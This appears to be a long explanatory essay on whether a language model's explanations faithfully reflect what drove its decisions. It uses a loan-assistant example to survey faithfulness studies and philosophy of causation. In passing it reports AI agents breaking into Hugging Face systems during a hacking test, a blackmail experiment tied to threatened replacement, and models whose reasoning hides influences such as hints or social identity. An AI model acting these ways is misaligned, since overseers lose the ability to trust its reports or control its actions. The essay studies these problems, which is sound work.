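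Suppose an AI assistant declines an applicant's file on one run and approves the identical file on the next. The only difference between the runs is the random numbers, so no consideration in the file explains why the assistant declined the first time and approved the second. It would be a mistake to look for a reason behind the difference.

The best reply is that the odds of a refusal depend on the file, not on the random draw. The chance is 95% when the file shows missed payments and debt, and 10% when it shows neither. Human choices vary too, and standard models of how people choose between products or journeys use the same formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Nobody concludes from those models that people don't choose. Keshet could answer that the random term in models of human choice stands for whatever the researcher doesn't know, whereas in a language model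 it is a real step that the software carries out after the model has finished computing.

That is a fair distinction, but the bank can remove the sampling step by setting the temperature to zero. The assistant would then give the same answer every time, and Keshet would still deny that it was responsible for its answers. So his conclusion depends on his claim that nothing in the model means anything to the model itself, not on sampling. He also accepts that free will requires responsiveness to reasons but not indeterminism. He thinks language models lack this responsiveness because their behavior is governed by statistical correlations rather than by control that responds to reasons. The loan table gives some reason to doubt that the two are incompatible, since the gap between 95% and 10% is a statistical pattern that also looks like a response to reasons.

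## Stated reasons against measured influence

Once the engineers have measured how far each line of the file shifts the chance of a refusal, they can compare the results with the assistant's own explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the choice, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Nobody can read that process directly from a large model, so every experiment uses a stand-in for it, and the choice of stand-in strongly affects whether the results look good or bad.

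### Planted hints

The best-known method plants a consideration that ought not to matter. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Later studies mostly follow four steps:

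1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers that pass the last step:

score = (switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

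Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the loan example, the hint would be a note in the file saying that the branch manager would decline this applicant. If the note turns an approval into a refusal and the assistant still writes "because of the two missed payments", the explanation fails the test.

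The score depends a lot on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts only reasoning that gives the hint as a reason for the answer, so a bare mention fails. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning that open models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. DeepSeek R1 scored 95.5% on its reasoning, far above the 39% Anthropic found. The two studies used different hints, but a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint in order to dismiss it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) placed the same preference in different parts of the prompt and found that the position matters too.

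The test would also give full marks to a model that mentioned every hint, including those that had no effect on it. Another weakness is that the test depends on models changing their answers because of hints. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, better models do this less often, which leaves few answers to score.

### Leaving out the hint

An explanation that omits an influential hint is incomplete. It doesn't follow that the reasons it does give were idle. Suppose the engineers try the manager's note on one applicant, with these invented results:

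| What the file shows | Chance of "decline" |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and the manager's note | 85% |
| Missed payments only | 30% |
| The note only | 25% |
| Neither | 10% |

The note raised the chance of a refusal by 55 percentage points, and the assistant did not mention it. But removing the missed payments, the reason the assistant gave, while keeping the note lowered the chance by 60 points, so the stated reason mattered at least as much. The planted-hint test can't detect this because it only changes the hint. To find out whether a stated reason affected the decision, the engineers have to remove it.

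*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends written reasoning by using other measures to recheck reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. One measure replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes. Another alters the model's weights so that it unlearns a step of the reasoning. Some of the reasoning passed these other tests. The paper also gives examples in which a hint changed the content of the reasoning without appearing in it.

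That fits the resampling experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which a hint's effect built up gradually over many sentences. In such cases the hint may work partly through the stated reasons. Similarly, a bank manager who dislikes an applicant may find two missed payments more serious than he otherwise would. The missed payments are still his reason for refusing, and his dislike explains why they seemed serious enough. The bank would want to know about the dislike, so an explanation that mentions only the missed payments is inadequate, even though they were his reason.

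### Penalising unnecessary mentions

A fairer score also penalises an explanation that cites something with no effect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use one that an earlier paper by Siegel and others introduced. One of their examples describes Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and asks whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. They record whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Over many questions, this gives four counts:

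| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a | b |
| Answer did not change | c | d |

The score is the correlation between the two records:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose the word changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the model mentioned it in 20 of those and in 10 of the other 50. Then φ is about 0.22. If the model mentioned the word every time, it would score 100% on the hint test but would get no credit here, because its mentions would not indicate which words had mattered.

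Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to report more accurately whether an inserted word had changed their decisions. Before training, both scored close to zero. One kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision, and their scores on this question rose to 0.537 and 0.552. But when asked to explain a decision, these models still often wrote that the word had no effect, so learning to detect an influence had not taught them to disclose it. The other kind rewarded explanations that mentioned the word exactly when it had changed the answer, and the explanations then scored 0.536 and 0.404. The researchers also inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer. For opinions, the paper reports the same pair of scores under both kinds of training, which may be a copying error, so the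 figures for single words are safer to use.

The researchers measured which words changed the models' answers only before training. Training may have changed the models' decisions as well as their explanations, and some of the training gains could come from that. A model could also learn to guess which words matter by reading the sentence, since anyone can see that "secretly" bears on Jordan's motives without knowing how a particular model reached its answer.

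### When answers rarely change

Small alterations often leave the answer unchanged, and this can make a simple score useless. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows the problem with models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, asked eight models about both pictures, and checked whether their explanations mentioned the object. The simple score is

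score = 1 − (answers that changed with no mention of the object) / (all pairs of pictures)

Only a changed answer can lower the score. In a sample of 500 pictures, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 9.4% of the time when the model answered before explaining. If its explanations had never mentioned the object, it would still have scored 90.6%. The models' average scores ranged from 89.5% to 95.1%, so they provide very little information about the explanations.

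The alternative is to measure how far the probabilities moved, even if the top answer stayed the same. For answer options k, with probabilities p before the edit and q after it,

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The researchers then correlate the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the object. For the loan assistant, removing the missed payments produces a shift of 0.05 for the first applicant's file and 0.80 for the file with little debt. Its explanations would score well if they cited missed payments mostly in files like the second.

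On this measure, explanations written after the answer did better than reasoning written before it. The average correlations were 0.303 against 0.200 on one set of pictures and 0.264 against 0.129 on the other, and the order was the same for all eight models on both sets. Already having the answer may help a model identify what supported it.

Part of the gap may come from noise. As a placebo, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, the placebo shifted its probabilities by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 for removing an object. When it reasoned first, the placebo shifted them by 0.079, more than half the 0.138 shift from removing an object. A noisier measure of influence would lower the correlation for reasoning-first answers even if the explanations were just as good. The comparison also counts any mention of the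 object as a stated reason, whether or not the model gave it as one.

### Comparing several considerations at once

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanations cite the considerations that most affect its answers. A second model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The researchers estimate how much each change alters the answers, count how often the explanations present each concept as influential, and correlate the two measures.

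Suppose removing the missed payments, the debt and the postcode from a file lowers the chance of a refusal by 40, 20 and 30 points respectively, and the assistant cites them in 90%, 50% and 0% of its explanations. The correlation between influence and citation rate is 0.44. If the assistant cited the postcode 70% of the time, the correlation would be 1. It would also be 1 if the assistant cited the three in only 9%, 5% and 7% of its explanations, so a high correlation does not mean that the assistant usually discloses its reasons.

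On questions designed to reveal social bias, Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the influence of people's social identity. On medical questions, some explanations misreported which evidence had mattered. The method relies on edits written by another model, so faults in those edits affect its results. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent. They also object that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between considerations.

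### Predicting similar cases

Mayne and colleagues get more encouraging results by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They turned tables of data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover into short descriptions, much like loan files. The test works as follows:

1. The model under test answers a question about one record and explains its answer.
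2. The researchers pick a real record from the same table that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first record and the answer, and predicts the answer for the new record.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the tested model's actual answer.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

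gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models, averaged over five predictors and 7,000 pairs of records. It was largest on diabetes records (43%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

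Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on such knowledge.

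An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while citing the wrong consideration. If applicants who miss payments usually have poor credit scores, an explanation that mentions only missed payments would fairly accurately predict the decisions of an assistant that considers only the score. The test therefore gives better evidence about how useful explanations are than about which reason moved the model.

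### Edits to the written reasoning

Another group of experiments checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote before it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open models on 7,186 problems, from mathematics to legal decisions. They planted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model carry on. They counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the conclusion that the model had reached by itself. A model passed if it met three conditions:

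- its original reasoning and answer were consistent with each other
- its reasoning and answer after the edit were also consistent, or it openly identified the flaw that made it change course
- its position in the reasoning, or its final answer, differed from the original

The models failed 49.7% of the time. The pass rate was 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal decisions. Most failures were inconsistencies after the edit, such as a model dropping the planted argument without comment and returning to its own answer.

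Under the third condition, an assistant can fail for responding as a careful employee would. Suppose the engineers plant "The applicant has always paid on time, so approve" in the assistant's reasoning. If the assistant points out that the file shows two missed payments and declines as before, it fails, because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Such cases probably explain only a minority of failures, since most came from inconsistency. More worryingly, adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to earlier training on sample answers lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another.

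In Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), *Breaking the Chain*, the models had to fill in a structured form, such as a marking scheme, before giving a result. A fixed rule determined which result followed from each form, so the researchers always knew what a model should answer after they edited an entry. They compared two figures:

- self-consistency: how often the model's result followed from its own form
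- strong faithfulness: how often that was true and the result also followed from the edited form

Across twelve open models, the second figure was about 18 to 23 points lower on three of the four datasets. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16% when it had to predict a program's output from a step-by-step trace. It could apparently work out the output from the program itself and ignore the trace.

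When the models instead passed the form to software that applied the rule, most of the gaps fell below three points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. But the software also prevents the model from reaching a result by another route, as the model seems to have done with the programs. A practical remedy for the bank would be to have the assistant fill in a checklist and ordinary software turn it into a recommendation, which would then depend on the checklist by design. The engineers would still have to test why the assistant filled in the checklist as it did.

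*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports the worst figures, but they are weak evidence. Khanzadeh reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o, had another model score the similarity of the new and old answers, and counted a violation when they were nearly the same. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. The paper describes 500 questions but reports results for 30 pieces of reasoning, and those three percentages can't all come from 30 cases. It also counts self-correction as a violation. In one example, the edited step denied that humans are warming the climate and the agent still gave its original answer, though an agent that changed its answer would be easy to mislead.

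### Why the results disagree

These experiments appear to conflict, since models don't mention hints they used and ignore edits to their reasoning, yet their explanations help people predict them. Cheah and colleagues separate two properties that help explain this. One is whether an explanation accurately reports what influenced a decision, and the other is whether the decision depends on the written reasoning. An assistant can have either property without the other. The table shows how three invented loan assistants would fare.

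| Assistant | Planted hint | Mentions compared with influence | Predicting similar cases | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its verdict first, then an accurate explanation | Passes | Passes | Helps | Has no prior reasoning to edit |
| Cites every line of the file each time | Passes | Fails | Helps little | Could pass or fail |
| Reasons its way to a verdict but omits the manager's note | Fails | Fails on the note | Helps, if other files have no note | Passes |

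A model that acknowledges a quarter of planted hints can still write explanations that remove a third of a predictor's mistakes. The planted hints, such as a professor's opinion or a manager's note, are considerations that a model has some incentive to leave out, because relying on them looks bad. Mayne and colleagues instead used ordinary considerations and averaged over thousands of cases, and they say it is still unclear how their results apply to models that try to conceal their reasoning.

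For a routine refusal, the optimistic results are more relevant because the files resemble the bank's and the assistant has little to hide. They justify treating the stated reason, "two missed payments", as useful evidence but not proof, because about one explanation in ten was badly misleading. If the bank suspects that the refusal depended on a factor the assistant would be unlikely to admit, it should rely on tests that alter that factor. The edited-reasoning experiments matter most to someone who hopes to supervise a model by reading or correcting its reasoning, and their results are discouraging.

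### Motives read from the reasoning alone

Investigators sometimes infer a system's motive from what it wrote and did, without altering anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior, written reasoning and collaboration. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

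This evidence is useful because the agents wrote their reasoning while working, not afterwards for a questioner, and investigators could compare it with what the agents did. But in the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that survival was the motive, although the remarks about survival had little effect on the behavior. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

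Agreement between a model's justifications and its choices is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral justifications of 13 models with their choices in six dilemmas. The two broadly matched for most models, but some gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted them poorly. Although a mismatch is a reason to doubt the justification, a match shows only that the justification is consistent with the choice, which was Davidson's point about Melden's driver.

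Researchers could in principle test METR's conclusion by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy, telling some of the agents exactly how the scoring works, and leaving everything else the same. If the agents attacked because they wanted to understand the scoring, far fewer of the informed agents should attack. Giving other agents the answers but not the scoring rules would test the rival explanation.

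## Several reasons that are each enough

A test that alters one reason at a time can miss the reasons behind a choice, even when each alteration changes nothing else. On the first applicant's file, such a test detects no effect from either the missed payments or the debt, because each is usually enough for a refusal without the other.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more considerations are at work and each would have been enough alone. Researchers who study neural networks usually change one part of a network and watch the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method assumes Lewis's idea that an effect depends counterfactually on its cause, so it systematically misses causes that have a duplicate.

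The proposed repairs are easiest to state when chance plays no part in the assistant's decisions. Suppose the assistant gives its verdict immediately, can only approve or decline, and runs at temperature zero. It then declines every file that shows missed payments, high debt or both, and approves every file that shows neither.

### Repairs to the but-for test

The simplest repair is to remove the reasons together. Taking out both the missed payments and the debt turns the refusal into an approval, so the refusal depends on the pair. The engineers also have to check that every reason in the set is needed. Removing the missed payments, the debt and the postcode also produces an approval, but so does removing only the first two, so the postcode doesn't belong in the set. The number of sets to test grows quickly with the number of considerations, and a file with ten has 1,023.

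The engineers can also run the test in reverse, starting from a file with neither problem and adding only the missed payments. The approval then becomes a refusal. Removing a consideration shows whether it was necessary, while adding it shows whether it was sufficient. In the original table, removing the missed payments makes a difference of 5 points, and adding them makes a difference of 80.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that causes are typically INUS conditions, meaning insufficient but non-redundant parts of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The missed payments alone are insufficient for a refusal, because there must also be an application and instructions under which missed payments count. The three together are sufficient, and the missed payments are non-redundant because the other two are not sufficient without them. The combination is unnecessary because the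 debt could replace the missed payments. The missed payments and the debt are therefore both INUS conditions.

Mackie added a restriction for particular events. Under it, the missed payments caused this refusal only if no sufficient combination without them was present. The combination containing the debt was present, so on his account neither consideration alone caused the refusal.

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, from 1985, has no such restriction. It counts a condition as contributing to a result if the condition was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. Courts need something like it when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. For the loan file, the application, the instructions and the missed payments are together sufficient for a refusal, and they stop being sufficient without the missed payments.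 The debt passes in the same way. The postcode fails because every set sufficient for a refusal remains sufficient without it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, from 2001, describes a case with equations, such as "decline if there are missed payments or high debt". It has three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Changing the proposed cause changes the outcome under some contingency, which is a setting of the other variables.
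3. No part of the proposed cause meets conditions 1 and 2 by itself.

The 2001 version and a 2005 revision allow the contingency to depart from the facts, as long as the refusal still occurs under it when the missed payments stay in the file. The engineers may therefore suppose that the debt was low. The missed payments then make the difference, so they are a cause, and by the same reasoning, so is the debt. Halpern's 2015 version allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. Because the debt was actually high, the refusal would still occur without the missed payments. In this version, the missed payments and the debt are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

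The 2001 and 2005 versions agree about this file but disagree when a consideration counts only in combination with another that is absent. Suppose a gap in employment counts against applicants only if they also have a court judgment for debt. An applicant has the gap, no judgment, and high debt. The 2001 version counts the gap as a cause of the refusal, because a contingency may add the judgment and remove the high debt. The 2005 version avoids this strange result by also requiring that the refusal still occur when only part of the contingency holds. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds a remaining anomaly in how the definition separates overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause cuts off another or makes it unnecessary.

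The 2015 wording seems the most useful for the clerk because it makes clear that the refusal depended on the pair, not on either member alone.

### Enough by itself, or acted on

None of these repairs shows that the assistant acted on the missed payments. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem in interpreting Kant, who held that a dutiful action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, describes a shopkeeper with two motives for not overcharging a customer. She wants to do her duty, and she knows that cheating would be bad for business in a competitive market. Either motive alone would have been enough.

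In *What Kant might have said*, Henson (1979) argued that Kant seems not to have noticed such cases. Henson distinguished two views of moral worth that Kant might have held. On one, the shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth if duty was present and would have been enough by itself. The corresponding test for the assistant would be to remove the debt and see whether it still declines.

Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that Henson's condition leaves the link between the motive and right action accidental. The two motives happen to agree now, but they may conflict if circumstances change. A shopkeeper who would be honest if profit were not at stake might still cheat once she had cornered the market. Course notes from Pomona College quote Herman's requirement that right action be "the nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern". In her view, duty must be the agent's primary motive. According to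 the notes, readers may wonder what "primary" means. This is a difficulty because the primary motive sounds very much like the one the agent acted on, which is what we wanted to identify.

Simmons agrees that a motive can be enough when the other is absent and still be outweighed when they conflict. The shopkeeper's principle might be "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to". In the loan file, removing the debt tests the missed payments without an opposing reason, while replacing it with large savings tests them against a reason to approve. The assistant might decline 90% of the time in the first test and 35% in the second (the 35% figure is invented).

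The conflict test may not be the right one for finding out what moved an agent, because a weak motive can be the one someone acts on when nothing opposes it. Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on duty in the groundwork*, defends a criterion for whether duty determined an action even when other motives were present, and argues that Herman's position fails if motives always work as causes. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, reports that Ferguson also suggested testing for accident by imagining the other motive absent rather than opposed. Fearnley replies that the agent treats the other motive as a reason in the actual case, so the test should include cases where it is still present.

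Fearnley proposes measuring how robust the actual motive is. For example, a politician might volunteer at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career. If her concern for the poor is so weak that she would stay home whenever the press was hostile, she deserves no moral credit. If she would volunteer in a good range of situations, she deserves some credit, and more as the range grows. Only normal situations count. A charity runner who would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start loses no credit for that, because the situation is unusual and much more demanding.

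For the assistant, normal situations would be the files the bank usually receives. The engineers could take real files with missed payments, vary the other facts within their usual range, and count how often the refusal persists. But Fearnley requires the agent to have acted for the right reasons in the actual case as well as in normal ones. Robustness measures the strength of the motive the agent acted on, so we have to identify that motive some other way. Simmons describes a parent who would help others on principle if love failed. Her commitment to the principle may be very robust, but she feeds her child from love.

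Latham, in *Are there any nonmotivating reasons for action?*, doubts that an agent can have several reasons for an action and act on only some of them. According to Ferguson, Latham concludes that we must take Kant at face value, so that an action has moral worth only when duty is the sole motive. If Latham is right, both motives moved the shopkeeper. Davidson's argument assumed that an agent can act on only some of their reasons, and the parent is a plausible example.

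Even if Latham is right about people, the question about the assistant remains, because his claim concerns reasons that an agent already holds. A line in a file is not yet such a reason, since the assistant may never have used it.

### Two assistants behind one table

Imagine two loan assistants, the weigher and the stopper. The weigher lets every problem in the file affect its verdict. It declines 10% of the time when it finds no problems, 90% when it finds one and 95% when it finds two. The stopper reads from the top, bases its verdict on the first problem it notices and ignores the rest. It overlooks any given problem in one run out of 16. It declines 95.3% of the time after noticing a problem and 10% of the time otherwise. With one problem in the file, its chance of declining is

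15/16 × 95.3% + 1/16 × 10% ≈ 90%

With two problems, it overlooks both in only one run out of 256, so the chance is

255/256 × 95.3% + 1/256 × 10% ≈ 95%

The two assistants therefore produce the same table. If the missed payments come first in the file, the stopper bases its verdict on them in 94% of runs, and in those runs "because of the two missed payments" fully states its reason. The same explanation from the weigher is incomplete because it leaves out the debt.

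Every repaired test gives the same result for both assistants if the engineers look only at the file and the recommendation. Halpern and Pearl's definition could distinguish the assistants if the equations included the steps in between, but the engineers would first have to discover those steps.

Swapping the order of the two problems doesn't tell the assistants apart, because both would still decline 95% of the time. The engineers need problems of unequal weight. Suppose a single missed payment with little debt leads to a refusal 60% of the time. They put the single missed payment in a file with high debt and try both orders. If an extra problem never makes the weigher less likely to decline, the refusal rates would be as follows.

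| Order in the file | Weigher | Stopper |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, then high debt | At least 90% | 65% |
| High debt, then one missed payment | At least 90% | 93% |

A large difference between the rows would be good but not conclusive evidence for the stopper, since models can be sensitive to position for other reasons. The engineers should therefore also move an irrelevant line up and down the file. Evidence from inside the model would also help. Information about the debt should affect the weigher's verdict during an ordinary run, but it should usually affect the stopper's verdict only after the engineers have removed the missed payments.

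### Altering several things together

To measure how two considerations combine, researchers can compare four rates:

interaction = p(both) − p(A only) − p(B only) + p(neither)

The interaction is negative when the considerations overlap and positive when their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. For the loan table, it is 95 − 90 − 90 + 10, or −75 points. The blackmail tests on smaller models followed the same design, with a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals as the two considerations. The interaction was +27 points for Gemma 3 12B and +18 for Ministral 8B. Removing either pressure eliminated nearly all the blackmail, so adding up the effects of the single removals would count the effect twice. For the loan file, the same sum would miss most of the effect.

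The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose each problem added the same amount to a model's log-odds of declining, and the probability of declining rose from 10% with no problems to 90% with one. With two, it would reach 99.9%. The interaction would be zero in log-odds but about −70 points in probability, because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the loan table, the interaction is also negative in log-odds, at about −3.6, so the two problems overlap even after allowing for that limit.

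Much of the work on language models alters words rather than reasons. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) studied a small model that rates how positive a text is. The researchers added words to "this movie is", separately and together. The effects of "horribly" and "bad" overlapped strongly. "Not" and "bad" had a strong positive interaction, as expected from a negation, and their effects overlapped somewhat because the model treated both words as negative. In "really bad", "bad" had a strong negative effect of its own.

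*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined models that sort users' messages by intent, and found a message whose classification stayed the same when any single word was removed. To check which methods could detect this, the researchers trained a model on messages with planted words. Some words were decisive alone, some duplicated each other and some worked only in pairs. In these last pairs, each word alone shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4, but both together shifted them by about 17. A method that measures each pair's interaction within many groups of the other words scored 0.901 out of 1 at identifying the types, while a Bayesian method scored 0.300. Testing a pair in a single context may therefore not be enough.

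Removing a single reason is also more informative when the reasons conflict. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested four models on artificial tasks with different amounts of duplicated evidence. Some tasks had conflicting cues, such as a review that praised the story and condemned the acting. On these tasks, three of the models had consistently high rates of dependence on a single part, between 28% and 35%. The fourth model scored at least 66% on every task, so the structure of the evidence isn't the only influence on the rate.

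In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) altered sets of attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, in three language models. They replaced the activations of all the heads in a set at once, and held some later heads at their original values so that these could not compensate. Their method learns which sets matter most by starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On all three models, this worked better than training on one head at a time, which suggests that some effects appear only when several heads change together.

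Removing more parts also makes it more likely that a change in the output reflects general damage, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how much each removal harmed the model's performance on unrelated tasks. A similar check for the loan file would be to remove two lines that should not matter, such as the applicant's phone number and the branch name, and confirm that the assistant still declines.

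## Backups that would have produced the same choice

The but-for test fails when two sufficient reasons both produce a refusal. It also fails when only one reason produces the refusal but something else would have produced the same refusal without it. This second case is called preemption, and its best-known example comes from an argument about free will.

### Frankfurt's case

Many philosophers held that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He began with Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones might be so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him, or so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Or he might act on his original reasons, though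 he would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already decided. Frankfurt thought Jones was fully responsible in this third case, but admitted that it would be very hard to know whether he had acted on his own reasons, the threat or both.

A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal himself unnecessarily. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and does nothing unless he sees that Jones is going to choose something else. He can tell because, for instance, Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If he had to, Black would use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him decide as Black wishes. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

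By the but-for test, the action does not depend on Jones's reason. If we took that reason away and left Black in place, Black would intervene when Jones was about to decide differently, and Jones would perform the same action. But Jones's reason did produce the action, because in the actual case Black did nothing.

Philosophers still disagree about what the case shows about responsibility. Fischer's *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (2012) defends Frankfurt against a dilemma. If Jones's earlier state of mind does not determine his decision, he can at least begin to decide otherwise before Black stops him. If it does determine his decision, calling him responsible assumes what Frankfurt was trying to prove. Fischer replies in part that Jones could only have given a different involuntary sign, such as raising his right eyebrow instead of his left, and that this is too slight to be what makes him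 responsible.

The dispute matters less for testing which reasons moved an agent, since Jones does what Black wants either way. But without Jones's reason, the eyebrow movement would change even though the action would stay the same, so an experimenter can learn more by recording the steps leading to a choice as well as the choice itself.

### A hard rule behind the model

Suppose the bank installs a new model that always declines applicants with missed payments and approves everyone else, regardless of debt. The bank also adds a hard rule in ordinary software that runs after the model. If the model approves a file that shows high debt, the software changes the recommendation to "decline".

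| What the file shows | Model's verdict | Hard rule | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debt | Decline | Changes nothing | Decline |
| High debt only | Approve | Overrides the model | Decline |
| Missed payments only | Decline | Changes nothing | Decline |
| Neither | Approve | Changes nothing | Approve |

The top row is the first applicant's file. The model declines it because of the missed payments, and the rule is the backup, like Black. When the engineers remove the missed payments, the model approves, the rule overrides it, and the clerk still reads "decline". An assistant that treated either problem as enough for a refusal would produce the same last column, so nobody can tell a backup from a second active reason using only the files and recommendations.

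Some of the fixes that help when two reasons are both active fail when one is only a backup. Removing both the missed payments and the debt turns the refusal into an approval, which wrongly suggests that the debt contributed to the refusal. A simple reading of the NESS test gives the same wrong result, because the application, the rule and the high debt are together sufficient for a refusal, and they are not sufficient without the debt.

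Halpern's 2015 definition gives the right answer if the equations include whether the rule acted. The rule did not act on this file, so we may hold that fact fixed while we remove the missed payments. The model then approves and the recommendation changes, so the missed payments are a cause. The debt is not a cause, because the model would have declined whatever the debt was. In practice, the engineers only need a log of when the rule acted.

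### Finks and masks

Philosophers found similar problems when they tried to define dispositions by what would happen under certain conditions, for example by defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. In 1994 C. B. Martin challenged such definitions with the original example of a fink, an imaginary device called the electro-fink, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. One version of the device senses that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. Another version makes a live wire dead in the same situation. In both cases, what happens when the conductor touches the wire is a poor guide to whether the wire was live beforehand.

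David Lewis accepted the objection in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), and pointed out that a device that makes a live wire dead need be nothing stranger than a fast circuit breaker. He also imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that would harden it as soon as anyone struck it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis thought it was just as fragile as they were, though it would not break. His repaired definition, slightly simplified, is:

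An object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the stimulus occurred and the object kept the property for long enough.

For the sorcerer's glass, B is its molecular structure. If the glass kept that structure when struck, it would break, so the definition correctly counts it as fragile.

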